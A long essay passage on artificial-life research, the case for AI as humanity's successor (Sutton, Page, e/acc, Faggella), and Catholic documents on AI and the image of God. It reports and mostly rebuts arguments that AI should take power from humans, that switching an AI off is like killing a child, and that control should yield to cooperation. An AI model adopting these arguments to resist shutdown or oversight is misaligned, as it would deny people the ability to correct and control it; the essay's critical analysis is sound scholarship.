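Helmreich's most disputed interpretation is about gender. He writes that a 1992 conference in Santa Fe felt at moments like a gathering of boys "single-handedly fathering new life". His publisher more bluntly described the researchers as "masculine gods of their cyberspace creations". In Genesis a male God makes living things without a female partner, and on this reading the programmers were doing the same. The pattern is common in stories, where Rava, Victor Frankenstein and old Rossum all make a man without a woman's help.

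Helmreich's evidence that it was at work in Santa Fe is mixed. By his informal counts, about 90 percent of the researchers were men, but men also dominated theoretical physics, where nobody was trying to create life. One speaker at the conference compared the relationship between programs to that of "father" and "son", and the roboticist Mark Tilden showed off a machine that was "just a few weeks old". But the programs in Tierra are called mothers and daughters. Biologists use the same terms for dividing cells, so they aren't evidence of what Ray thought of women, and the speaker's use of "father" and "son" may not be evidence of such attitudes either.

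Helmreich himself says that this interpretation "misses many other meanings". Some people at the conference hoped that artificial life would teach respect for nature. A young researcher he calls Gerald told him that human engineering nearly always looks "ludicrously simple" beside living things, and hoped that simulations would make hard-headed scientists care more about animals and ecosystems. Gerald had tried to copy living things and come away impressed by them, which is nearly the opposite of wanting to be God.

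### Taking jokes seriously

The institute issued an early version of Helmreich's work as a working paper. It compared the scientists' belief that their programs were alive to the beliefs of the Trobriand Islanders, a western Pacific people whom anthropologists have often studied. Hayles reports that the institute's administrators called the work unscientific, said it misrepresented the institute's research, and removed it from the shelves and the publications list.

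Scientists who read Helmreich's book objected that it takes playful language literally. He interprets "seed," programmers' word for a number that starts a random process, as an image of sperm. He treats Langton's reputation as the field's "guru" as a sign of religion, though in computing a guru is just a helpful expert. Programmers also call each other wizards, and people don't take this as a sign that they believe in magic.

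Another complaint about Helmreich's method is that he finds bias whether or not a simulation includes sex. He sees heterosexual assumptions in simulated creatures that reproduce in pairs, and men writing women out of reproduction in simulations that leave sex out. If he would find bias in either design, the researchers' choice of design isn't evidence of it.

Some of the religious imagery is also Helmreich's own. He describes Larry Yaeger, who had long grey hair and wore a T-shirt to give a talk about a simulated world, as a "beardless hacker rendition of the fatherly God". Tilden gave the audience his own version of Asimov's laws of robotics, which began with "Protect thine ass" and had little apparent theological content.

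Jokes can still be evidence, because people are unlikely to joke about being God unless the comparison comes easily to them, and Helmreich recorded how often it did. But to show that the old stories shaped the science as well as the conversation, he would need a design choice that a creation story explains and engineering doesn't. Ray needed Tierra's reaper, however biblical it may sound, because without it the memory would fill up and the program would stop. Masoud Yazdani, a professor of digital media, called Helmreich's book a "rewarding read" in his Times Higher Education review, *Scientists who need to get ALife* (1999).

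The hostility didn't last. The field's own journal, *Artificial Life*, later published Helmreich's review essay *Life Is a Verb*, which describes a shift among scholars of culture from criticism of artificial life to conversation with the field.

### One example among many

Artificial life researchers changed how people could use the word "life". Langton wanted biology to place "life-as-we-know-it" within a larger picture of "life-as-it-could-be". Ray (1994), in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, complained that biologists had observed "only a single instance of life", the one on Earth. In this usage, all the plants, animals and bacteria on Earth make up one example of life, and a program like Tierra is another.

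The scientific motive for creating artificial life is sound, since it is hard to know from one case which features of life are universal. But Tierra is a poor second case, because Ray modelled its mutations, cell-like boundaries and pattern matching on life on Earth. He couldn't learn much from finding that the two were alike in these ways. Tierra's parasites are more informative because they evolved without his designing them.

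Using the word "life" more broadly also made it easier to imagine organisms being replaced. Helmreich (2011), in *What Was Life?*, recalls that for artificial life researchers, life could be separated from carbon "and might one day supersede organic life". Moravec expected the same of robots. Hayles explains that the idea is persuasive if living beings are essentially information processors, because humans are then competing with machines that evolve far faster, and it is "only a matter of time" before the machines win. She rejects this premise because people have bodies, and describing people without their bodies already assumes that the machines will win.

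People can call a program alive without valuing it more than a forest, or even valuing it much at all. Bacteria are alive, and people kill millions of them when they wash their hands. At an artificial life conference in 1994, Ray proposed releasing Tierra on the internet as a digital nature reserve that would run on people's computers while they slept. He also proposed protecting the rainforest in Costa Rica.

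## The case for AI as humanity's successor

Unlike Thomas Ray, who wanted reserves for both digital organisms and the rainforest, successionists think it would be good for AI to take over from humanity, or at least that nobody should resist it. Moravec argued for something similar in the 1980s, but over the past decade the view has gained a name, well-known advocates in the AI industry and an invitation-only symposium.

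### A quarrel at a birthday party

The best-known clash over succession took place at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* cites the book *Life 3.0*, in which the physicist Max Tegmark recalls that Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal essay, adds that Page thought it wrong to restrain digital minds and wanted to let the best minds win. When Musk objected that the machines might destroy humanity, Page called him a speciesist. In one version, quoted in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

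Another account dates the quarrel to 2013. None of these accounts comes from Page, so they are better evidence of what Musk and Tegmark remember than of what he believes.

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The charge would be fair against someone willing to torture a conscious machine. But to avoid speciesism, Musk would only have to give digital minds' interests equal weight. He could do that without agreeing that they should replace humanity, just as people oppose sexism without proposing that women replace men. Page would also have to argue that digital minds would matter more than people, and that this would justify replacing people.

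Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, expects similar accusations to become common. On the podcast *Machine Learning*, he predicts that people will discriminate against AIs by saying they don't really feel pain or have goals, and that society will eventually have to overcome this. He may be right, but saying that a machine feels no pain is discrimination only if the machine does feel pain.

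### Four claims under one name

People who get called successionists make at least four different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One claim is that succession is inevitable. This is only a forecast, which someone could make in despair, but Sutton makes it cheerfully. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

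Some also argue that succession is permissible. Landymore reports that Sutton told the Wall Street Journal "I think it would be OK" for humans to go if they really were holding the universe back. Others permit succession only in an emergency. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) argues that people should preserve humanity, but that if climate change or an incurable virus brought it close to extinction, a successor might pass on what was valuable about it. The essay *Why I am not a successionist*, though critical of succession, also accepts it in such an emergency.

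A stronger claim is that succession would be good. A 2026 essay from the research group Forethought argues that people should hand control to AIs that think about moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities because of them. It argues that such AIs would probably be more virtuous than people, much smarter, and quicker to make hard decisions when AI is improving very fast. The proposal is about who has control, and humans could go on living under it. Of all the arguments for succession, this one depends least on a story, since it would be just as strong without any mention of cosmic evolution. It does depend on whether developers can make a virtuous AI and distinguish it from one that behaves well only during testing.

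The last claim is that people should hasten succession, which is the position of Guillaume Verdon's movement, effective accelerationism.

None of these claims implies the next. People go to the doctor even though death is inevitable, and few parents try to hurry their children's growing up, though it is good for children to grow up. In the abstract of a talk, in *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) moves from a forecast to a recommendation in one sentence. He presents AI as a new stage in the universe's history that is bound to come, and concludes that people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He used the same phrase at a conference in Edmonton, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. But the inevitability of AI would not by itself be a reason to welcome it, just as it is not a reason to welcome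 an earthquake.

### Can anyone stop it?

Sutton gave his argument for inevitability in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation runs the whole world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to build superintelligence.
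4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AI, or to humans who have augmented themselves with AI.

The two steps about research look more plausible every year. The step about disagreement is less certain, because governments can sometimes hold back a technology without agreeing on much else. They phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and nobody is known to have cloned a human being. But countries would lose far more by giving up AI than they did by giving up these things. Stopping AI may well be extremely hard, as Sutton argues, but that doesn't make it inevitable.

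The claim that greater intelligence brings greater power is plausible when the gap is as wide as the one between humans and other animals. It is much less plausible among humans, since highly intelligent people such as physicists don't run most countries.

Even if every step of Sutton's argument is true, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A world run by people with computer implants would still be run by people, so many opponents of succession could accept that half of his prediction. People could also lose power without dying out. Sutton points out that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments, and they have survived.

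Patel accepted all four steps but still wanted to influence what kind of AI takes over. He compared AI to political revolutions. A Russian unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s had good reason to ask what kind of change was proposed before supporting it. Sutton agrees that succession could turn out well or badly. If so, its inevitability makes careful preparation more important.

### The will of the universe

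Most advocates want to say more than that succession will happen. They tell a story about why people should welcome it, which can be written as an argument:

1. The universe tends toward greater intelligence.
2. Humans are one stage in that process.
3. AI is humanity's offspring.
4. Parents should yield to their children.
5. Therefore humans should yield to AI.

Verdon, a physicist, has done the most to develop the idea of a cosmic trend. He founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022 and promoted it online as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes revealed his identity (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

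They begin with "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with a supply of energy can rearrange itself in ways that capture more of it. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy, or disorder. Living things do this, and they do more of it when they reproduce. Intelligence helps them find new supplies of energy. In their account, consciousness appears once intelligence is complex enough, and capitalism is a further form of intelligence that directs resources to whoever uses them best.

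According to the notes, people should follow the "will of the universe" by speeding all this up, and consciousness will have to move into a non-biological form to reach the stars. E/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

The physics doesn't show that the universe favours intelligence. A forest fire can use up decades of stored energy in an afternoon, and nobody considers it more advanced than the forest. The history of life is not much better evidence. The highest level of intelligence among species has risen over time, but after about four billion years most organisms are still microbes, and the evidence comes from a single planet.

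Even if the universe does tend toward greater intelligence, that is no reason to help the trend along. A reader who commented on the notes imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, since bodies do tend to decay, but that doesn't justify withholding treatment. If the trend toward greater intelligence already exists, it also shouldn't depend on people choosing to advance it.

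A better argument in the notes is that the trend has produced good things so far. If every species in our ancestry had been afraid of what might branch off from it, humans would not exist. That is true, and most people are glad to exist. This is a reason for the newcomers to be grateful, but it gives the earlier species no reason to make way. Humans have logged apes' forests and kept apes in zoos, and an ape that could foresee this would have had a decent case for preventing humans.

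Much of the rest is an argument against regulation. Beff Jezos and bayeslord think society is too complex for central planners to understand, and that competition copes with change better. They cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they summarise as saying that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. These arguments may be a reason to leave AI companies alone, but they have little to do with succession. If variety is valuable, that is even a reason not to let humanity die out.

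Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion", and the notes refer to "having faith" in the process of adaptation. Geraci had to infer a religious pattern from the structure of Moravec's forecasts, whereas Verdon uses religious language himself. His view resembles the belief in divine providence, in which history is heading somewhere good and the faithful can help it along. But believers trust providence because they think God is good, and thermodynamics gives no similar reason to expect a good outcome.

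Sutton tells his own cosmic story in four stages. Dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed beings. He calls plants and animals "replicators", which copy themselves without understanding how they work. People likewise have children without knowing how intelligence works. Sutton expects people to understand the minds they design, and he expects those minds to design others. He told Patel that people should be proud of starting this transition.

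Perhaps they should, but the sequence gives no reason to think that they should also leave. Each stage in Sutton's history depends on earlier ones that still exist. Stars remained after planets formed, and life on Earth would soon end without the sun.

### Do parents step aside?

Sutton thinks people can choose to see AIs as "our offspring" and celebrate what the AIs achieve, or to see them as separate from us and be horrified.

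People can become parents by choice, as in adoption. Ashkenazi similarly asked whether making a golem might be like bringing up an orphan. But a couple who adopt a child take on duties for themselves, not for their neighbours. Kinship also isn't enough to justify trust. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand over power.

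The comparison with children also fits badly with Sutton's own distinction between replication and design. Parents can't choose most of what a child will be like, which is partly why people don't blame them for all of it. The more thoroughly engineers design a mind, the less it resembles a child and the more they are responsible for how it behaves.

Parents usually yield to their children because the parents grow old and the children grow up. If an AI were a person, it would have a claim to run its own life, much as a grown child does. But humanity as a whole doesn't age as a parent does, because new people keep being born. Children also need the same air and food as their parents, so they have their own reasons to protect the air and food supply, while an AI would have much less reason to do so.

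Parents also give up much less than successionists ask of humanity. When children grow up, their parents let them make their own decisions and may eventually hand over the family business, but the parents keep their homes, their votes and their lives. At most, the comparison supports letting some AIs run their own affairs one day, while people continue to run theirs.

Humanity already has children, and leaving everything to a brilliant machine would disinherit them. *Why I am not a successionist* favors a future in which "our actual descendants" spread over the planets, even if they do so more slowly and produce less value in total.

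In reply, Sutton asked the Wall Street Journal whether any parent would want a button to turn their child off for doing the wrong thing. No parent would, and if an AI is conscious, threatening to switch it off permanently is threatening to kill it. But parents can manage without a button because a child starts out weak and can't make a thousand copies of itself, and because police and courts deal with adults who do serious harm. Giving up the button is much harder with a machine that nobody understands and that may soon be stronger than its makers.

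Sutton recommends cooperation instead of control. At a conference in Toronto in 2023, he argued that people should treat some AIs more like citizens than tools, and that it would be unethical to treat powerful ones as slaves, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. He also said that AIs don't need to share human goals exactly, because people with different goals manage to live together. In Singapore two years later, he said that many calls for safety are "really calls for centralised control" and that he wants a world in which AI finds cooperation natural, according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

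This is an attractive ideal, and it is roughly how people already deal with strangers. But people cooperate partly because few are strong enough to do without others. If Sutton's forecast is right, AI will keep gaining power, and it will have less of this reason to cooperate as people come to depend on AI.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, was more reassuring at the Toronto conference, saying that the historical record has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is hard to believe, because humans have wiped out many species, including the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, usually for food or land rather than out of ill will.

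Sutton's own example is even less comforting. To clarify Patel's point about future generations, he suggested that humans might be like the Neanderthals "that give rise to Homo sapiens". The Neanderthals were mainly close relatives of modern humans rather than their ancestors. They disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe, leaving a small share of their DNA in people alive today.

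When Patel pressed Sutton on steering AI's development, Sutton warned against feeling entitled to always have things our way because "we are here first". He thinks humanity's record is poor, so he is open to change. He also called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go as one wants, and suggested that people concentrate on their families and other local goals. But it isn't aggressive to want one's grandchildren to have a place in the world, and a company that builds humanity's replacement imposes its preferences on far more people than someone who asks it not to.

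Sutton then conceded that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Many people will never volunteer to be succeeded. If Sutton means this, by his own standard it would be wrong to go ahead without their consent, even if succession is inevitable.

He doesn't seem to hope for human extinction, though. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, an interviewer asked him whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right at Oak Lab, the company he had recently co-founded. "I don't think that's true at all," he said, adding that the world would become more exciting for humans.

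In Shanghai in September 2025, he called fear of AI exaggerated and said that people who benefit from the fear stoke it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some probably do, but other people benefit from optimism about AI, including anyone with an AI company, and neither motive is evidence of whether the fear is justified.

### Passing on the flame

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. His case for succession doesn't depend on AI being anyone's child. In September 2025 he held a symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

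Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying this flame, but perhaps not the best one. He asked whether people shouldn't let AI carry it if AI could take it much further and have blissful experiences and forms of value that humans can't imagine. He contrasted these "cosmic questions" with tying morality forever to human chromosomes, and told the Wall Street Journal, more rudely, that moral value would not stay with creatures with opposable thumbs until the end of the universe.

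Faggella is probably right that present-day humans are not the best thing the universe will ever contain, but few of his opponents need to claim otherwise. At the symposium Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, asked only that AI be a tool that helps people flourish. The flame metaphor doesn't show that humans must give way to a successor, since one torch can light another without going out. Faggella would need a separate argument that the two can't both exist, perhaps because they would compete for land and energy, and another that the successor should win.

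Musk is said to have used almost the same image against Page, calling human consciousness a precious flicker of light that nobody should snuff out. The e/acc notes describe moving "the light of consciousness" out of biology. All three value consciousness but disagree about how much it depends on humans.

If the successor is not conscious, Faggella's flame goes out. The e/acc notes dismiss the danger of unconscious "zombie" intelligences because conscious ones would out-compete them, but they give no evidence. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, though hardly anyone thinks they are conscious. The cosmologist Martin Rees was a guest in Faggella's interview series, in The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* (2025). According to Faggella's summary, Rees thinks it would be a greater tragedy to waste the chance of a more diverse and powerful future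 than to lose our species. Nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine, so stepping aside now would be a terrible gamble even for someone who agrees with Rees.

Faggella presumably sees some of this, since the word "worthy" rules out many possible successors. His January 2026 conversation with the writer Robert Wright included a segment on succession scenarios to avoid, according to the programme for Wright's *AI After Us*. Anyone who thinks only some successors would be worthy has a strong reason to reject e/acc's demand for speed, because rushing makes an unworthy one more likely.

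After the talks, Samuel joined a couple of dozen attendees for drinks on a hotel balcony. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and accepted that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said the human spirit would live on even if no humans survived, because developers had trained AI on human writing. "So on the cosmic level," the researcher said, "I'm okay with it." Shakespeare lives on in this sense through his writing, but few living writers would think that the survival of their work made it acceptable to kill them.

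### How many people believe it

Samuel writes in Vox that successionism is "not a fringe view", because people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, along with people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. But not everyone who attended agreed with successionism. Carson, for example, did not. Faggella told him that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", which, if true, suggests that successionism is rare elsewhere. Some guests were transhumanists, who hope to keep some version of humanity going, while others wanted descendants that leave humanity behind.

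Other observers differ on how common this view is. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told the Wall Street Journal that few people believe AI should replace humans, but that those who do hold positions of "great influence". The Journal's essay called the view "niche". *Why I am not a successionist* suggests that a large fraction of people in AI safety would endorse replacement by a good enough AI. In a 2026 interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on the AI industry, lists belief in a worthy successor as one of several motives among AI builders, alongside optimism for humanity and a sense that technology can't be stopped.

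None of these people cites a survey. They are generalising from people they happen to know or meet, and a journalist writing about successionists will meet a lot of them.

Famous supporters of e/acc are weak evidence too. The investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Verdon online, "you cannot outaccelerate me," which reads like a joke. All three may simply want to build technology quickly and with little regulation.

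The votes de Garis took at his talks are closer to a count of opinion, but they cover only his own audiences. A proper survey of AI researchers would have to ask separately whether succession is inevitable, permissible, good or worth hastening, since a researcher who thinks it is inevitable may dread it.

A small group could still matter a great deal if its members ran the leading AI companies. But Landymore points out that Sutton, its most distinguished advocate, neither makes the decisions at the big technology firms nor designs their models. Oak Lab's founders plan to start with only a handful of people.

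## Catholic teaching on AI and the image of God

Successionists ask humanity to make way for something better. The Catholic Church, which has about 1.4 billion members, has published three documents since January 2025 that answer them and also address the people who build AI. The Church teaches that invention is good and can even be a way of working with God, but that nothing may take humanity's place. Both teachings rest on the belief that God made humans in his image, so both depend on what that image is.

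### Three readings of the image

In *Creating in Our Own Image*, Herzfeld (2002) sorts the many interpretations of the image of God into three groups, which locate the image in a capacity, a task or a relationship. Herzfeld, a computer scientist who also writes theology, finds the same three ideas in AI research.

Until the Reformation, most theologians tied the image of God to a capacity, usually reason, which Greek philosophers had considered the most godlike human trait. Early AI researchers likewise treated intelligence as a property they could isolate and write down as symbols and rules. Their programs did well at chess but badly at things a two-year-old can do, such as recognising a face or following a simple story.

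If the image of God is the ability to reason, a machine that seems to reason raises a serious problem. Either it has the image too, or it doesn't really reason, or the image involves more than reason. Newborn babies and people in comas raise a problem too, because they can't reason, yet hardly any Christian thinks they lack the image. The usual reply is that they still have a rational nature, even if they can't use it. This explains how they can have the image, but it excludes the machine only if a nature is more than a set of abilities.

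The Old Testament scholar Gerhard von Rad understood the image of God as a task, which is to represent God's rule on earth. He compared humans to the statues that ancient kings set up of themselves in provinces they didn't visit. Herzfeld thinks this reading lies behind the fear of being replaced by machines, because a machine may do the task better. Herzfeld also mentions a 93-year-old friend who can do very little but is still in the image of God.

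But von Rad's comparison suggests that the fear is misplaced. A statue represents the king because he put it there, not because it is good at governing. Likewise, if God gave humans the job of looking after the earth, a more capable machine could help with the work, but its ability wouldn't entitle it to the job.

The Swiss Protestant theologian Karl Barth held that the image of God is relationship, first between people and God and then among people. In Genesis 1:26 God says "Let us make", and Barth read the plural as a conversation within God, who is three persons in Christian teaching. Barth gave four tests of a real human encounter: the two parties look each other in the eye, speak and listen to each other, help each other, and do so gladly.

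Herzfeld thinks Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, rests on a similar idea, because it measures intelligence by how well the machine relates to someone. Herzfeld wrote in 2002 that no computer had come close to passing, but that is no longer true, so machines now meet at least part of Barth's second test. The other tests are harder to meet, since helping gladly means helping freely, and Herzfeld argues that a real partner would need self-consciousness and free will.

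Herzfeld concludes that people who find their centre in relationships "need not fear replacement". This is too optimistic about human relationships, since some people would rather talk to a chatbot than to their spouse. It is more convincing about the relationship with God, who presumably won't lose interest in people because they have built intelligent machines.

### Turing on souls

In the paper that introduced the imitation game, Turing (1950) considered the religious objection that machines cannot think because thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to men and women but not to animals or machines.

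Turing accepted none of this, but he answered in theological terms. He argued that the objection seemed to limit God's power, since God could surely give an elephant a soul if he wanted to. God would probably do so only if the elephant also had a brain good enough to use one, and Turing said the same of a machine. Engineers would not be usurping God's power to create souls any more than parents do. In both cases, he wrote, people are "instruments of His will providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

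Turing's comparison between building thinking machines and having children is a good reply to the charge of playing God, and it fits Catholic doctrine perhaps better than he knew. The Church teaches that God creates every soul directly and that parents don't produce it. But the Church also objects to some ways of making children, including in vitro fertilisation, partly because it thinks a child should not be the product of a technical process. A Catholic could therefore accept Turing's comparison and still object to a company manufacturing beings with souls.

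Turing's reply also shows only that God could give a machine a soul, not how anyone would find out whether he had. Turing called it "mere speculation" and said theological arguments didn't impress him much. He recalled that people in Galileo's time had quoted the Book of Joshua, in which the sun stands still, to refute Copernicus. That is a fair warning against taking facts about machines from scripture, but astronomers settled the question about the sun by observation, and nobody has an instrument that detects souls. In *God, souls, and Turing*, Bringsjord (2010) argues that the theological objection is much stronger than Turing and most later writers have supposed.

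### What a person is worth

The first of the three documents is *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note issued by two Vatican departments and approved by Pope Francis. It combines all three readings of the image, describing humans as rational (paragraphs 13–15), made for relationships (18–20), and called to cultivate and care for the world (24–25). It also stresses the importance of the body, teaching that soul and body form a single nature (16) and that people learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset in ways that no device working only with data can match (33).

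The Vatican uses this account to make two arguments about AI, and one is much better than the other.

The Vatican's weaker argument is about what AI can't do. It holds that AI performs tasks but does not think (12), that it can't feel empathy (61), and that only a human can be a moral agent (39). Future AI could give reason to revise some of these claims. For example, the Vatican writes that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" (32), where "currently" is a sensible qualification. No machine's behavior could disprove some of the others. In a footnote, the Vatican says that even if a future AI appeared truly intelligent, it "would still remain functional in nature". That may be right, but it doesn't help people predict what such a machine could do to them.

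The better argument is that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God and doesn't depend on skills or achievements (34). An unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person all have that worth in full. A machine that outdid every human at every task would not affect this argument. Young Rossum in *R.U.R.* applies the opposite standard, judging workers' worth by the work they do.

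If people's worth doesn't depend on their abilities, the Church has little reason to insist that machines lack ability. The Vatican still wants to say that AI is "a tool, not a person" (59), but by its own reasoning it can't base this on a lack of ability, since an unconscious patient is still a person. The reason must be that God has not made the machine a person. Turing's argument that God could give a soul to an elephant makes it hard to be sure of that in every future case.

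The Vatican also warns against worshipping AI (104–106). It says AI is more seductive than the idols the psalmist mocked, which have mouths but do not speak, because AI can speak, "or at least gives the illusion of doing so". The Vatican argues that the worshippers would really be worshipping humanity, because people design AI, train it on human material and keep it running. This is a better objection to Anthony Levandowski's church than Isaiah's mockery of people who pray to a log, since it applies even if the idol is useful. The argument closely follows Herzfeld, who warned in 2002 that people who look to AI for someone to share their being and responsibilities will have made "a stand-in for God". The note cites a book that Herzfeld co-edited.

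The Vatican says the risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but it considers misuse by malicious people more pressing (101–102). It also concedes that human control over AI systems may diminish as they learn more independently (45).

### Two ways to go beyond the human

The note only briefly mentions people who welcome the end of humanity, but the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* ("Where are you going, humanity?") discusses them at length. The commission is a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, and Leo XIV approved the document before it came out in March 2026.

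The commission says that transhumanists hope to overcome even ageing and death but still put humans at the centre (14). Posthumanists in the strict sense deny that there is a human form worth preserving, and they blur the boundary between people and machines (15). Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella don't quite fit either description, since they expect a successor to humanity more than a human-machine hybrid. But they agree with the posthumanists that the human form needn't last, and much of what the commission says applies to them.

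The commission says that wanting to surpass oneself is part of human nature (23). It uses Dante's word *transumanar* (to pass beyond the human) and quotes Pope Francis: "We become fully human when we become more than human" (24). It approves of surpassing oneself when this opens a person to God, but rejects it when it means "the replacement or suppression of the human".

The Church and Hans Moravec both want people to become something greater. Robert Geraci emphasized such resemblances, and the theologians point out this one themselves when they contrast the dream of "becoming like gods" with a share in God's life that people receive as a gift. They disagree with Moravec about who brings about the change and whether individuals survive it.

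The commission then criticises the two movements (57–62), with mixed success. It suspects them of "resentment" towards real life. Some transhumanists probably do resent having a body, but that is weak evidence against their views. People who hate being ill are right to want medicine, and the commission doesn't explain why people who hate growing old are so different. It also remarks that transhumanist manifestos don't readily mention prayer (102), but this doesn't distinguish them from most other manifestos.

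The commission's questions about power are harder to dismiss. It asks who will decide which people get the improvements, and what will happen to a "primitive, pre-technological humanity" that others regard as doomed (59). The concern has some basis, since a biologist at Faggella's symposium accepted that only a select group would make the transition.

The commission makes its best point against the successionists in a passage about the cross. It says Christians should look at history "from the perspective of the victims", because a process of inevitable progress "risks trampling over the corpses of the defeated" (97). Sutton's history of the universe sounds magnificent if the listener identifies with whatever comes next, but it leaves out the perspective of those who were replaced, such as the Neanderthals. People can accept this objection without believing in the resurrection.

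### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo XIV signed his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI, on 15 May 2026. An encyclical is a papal letter, and it carries more authority than either of the earlier documents. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers in the industrial revolution, and spoke at its launch ten days later, according to the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The International Theological Commission recalls that he had already connected his choice of name with AI, which he regards as part of "another industrial revolution".

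Leo contrasts two biblical building projects. In Genesis 11, people who share one language decide to build a city and a tower with its top in the heavens, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God confuses their language and scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court gets permission to rebuild the ruined walls of Jerusalem. Families, priests, goldsmiths and perfume-makers each repair a stretch, many of them near their own homes.

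The two groups differ in why they build and who takes part. Since both build, the contrast can't be an argument against technology, which suits a pope who wants to criticise the AI industry without telling people to stop inventing things.

Some biblical scholars would object to this use of Babel. Theodore Hiebert has argued that the story explains why the world has so many languages and cultures, and isn't about pride and punishment. The builders say they fear being scattered, and never say they want to overthrow God. Other scholars read the story as a satire on Mesopotamian empires, since Babel is the Hebrew name for Babylon and the tower resembles the city's temple towers.

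The reading about empire supports Leo's argument. A single language and a single project, directed from one centre, are a reasonable image of a technology that a few companies control, and the Vatican had already criticised that control in its 2025 note. Hiebert's reading fits the argument less well but does not defeat it. If God wanted many cultures instead of one, there is still a reason to object to a world in which everyone consults the same three or four chatbots.

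Nehemiah is a less comfortable model than he first appears. He makes the rich return the fields they have taken from indebted neighbours, which fits the spirit of *Rerum Novarum*. But he also builds a wall that keeps people out, tells his opponents from neighbouring peoples that they have no share in Jerusalem, and later beats men and pulls out their hair for marrying foreign women. Leo can use the shared labour and leave out the rest, as preachers generally do, but he is then choosing the parts that fit his own idea of good building. The two stories illustrate that idea well but aren't evidence for it.

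### Growing an AI

In paragraph 98, Leo describes AI as "cultivated" more than built. This fits language models, because developers train a model's abilities instead of programming them line by line.

Describing AI as cultivated fits badly with an earlier Vatican claim that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them" (2025 note, no. 45). A gardener doesn't assign goals to a vine, but is still responsible if it damages a neighbour's fence, and perhaps more so for having planted something unpredictable. The description therefore implies that AI's makers have less control over it but no less responsibility for it, which seems about right.

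Leo treats invention as a way of sharing in God's creation (111), which means a maker needn't be God's rival. The Church had said similar things before, and the Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner expressed the idea by calling the human being a "created co-creator", a term that first appeared in 1984, according to Patheos' *Creating an AI Co-Creator?*.

Leo's argument does not go nearly as far as Kevin Kelly's "derivative gods", and Genesis gives Leo some support. In Genesis 5:3 Adam has a son "in his likeness, after his image", the phrase that Moravec used for robots. People can pass on the image by having children, but nothing in Genesis suggests they can put it into something they manufacture.

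### Never replaced or surpassed

Leo warns against transhumanist and posthumanist narratives (115–117), and he later insists that humanity must never be replaced or surpassed (126–128).

Leo's use of "surpassed" makes most sense as a claim about standing. However capable machines become, they don't acquire a better right to the future, and people don't lose theirs. He can't have meant that no machine should be better than people at anything useful, because machines have been better at some useful tasks for centuries. They now surpass people at a great many, and the Vatican's 2025 note acknowledges that they can "supersede what humans are able to do in many fields" (9). He also can't have meant that people should never become more than they are, given what his own theologians had written about Dante two months earlier.

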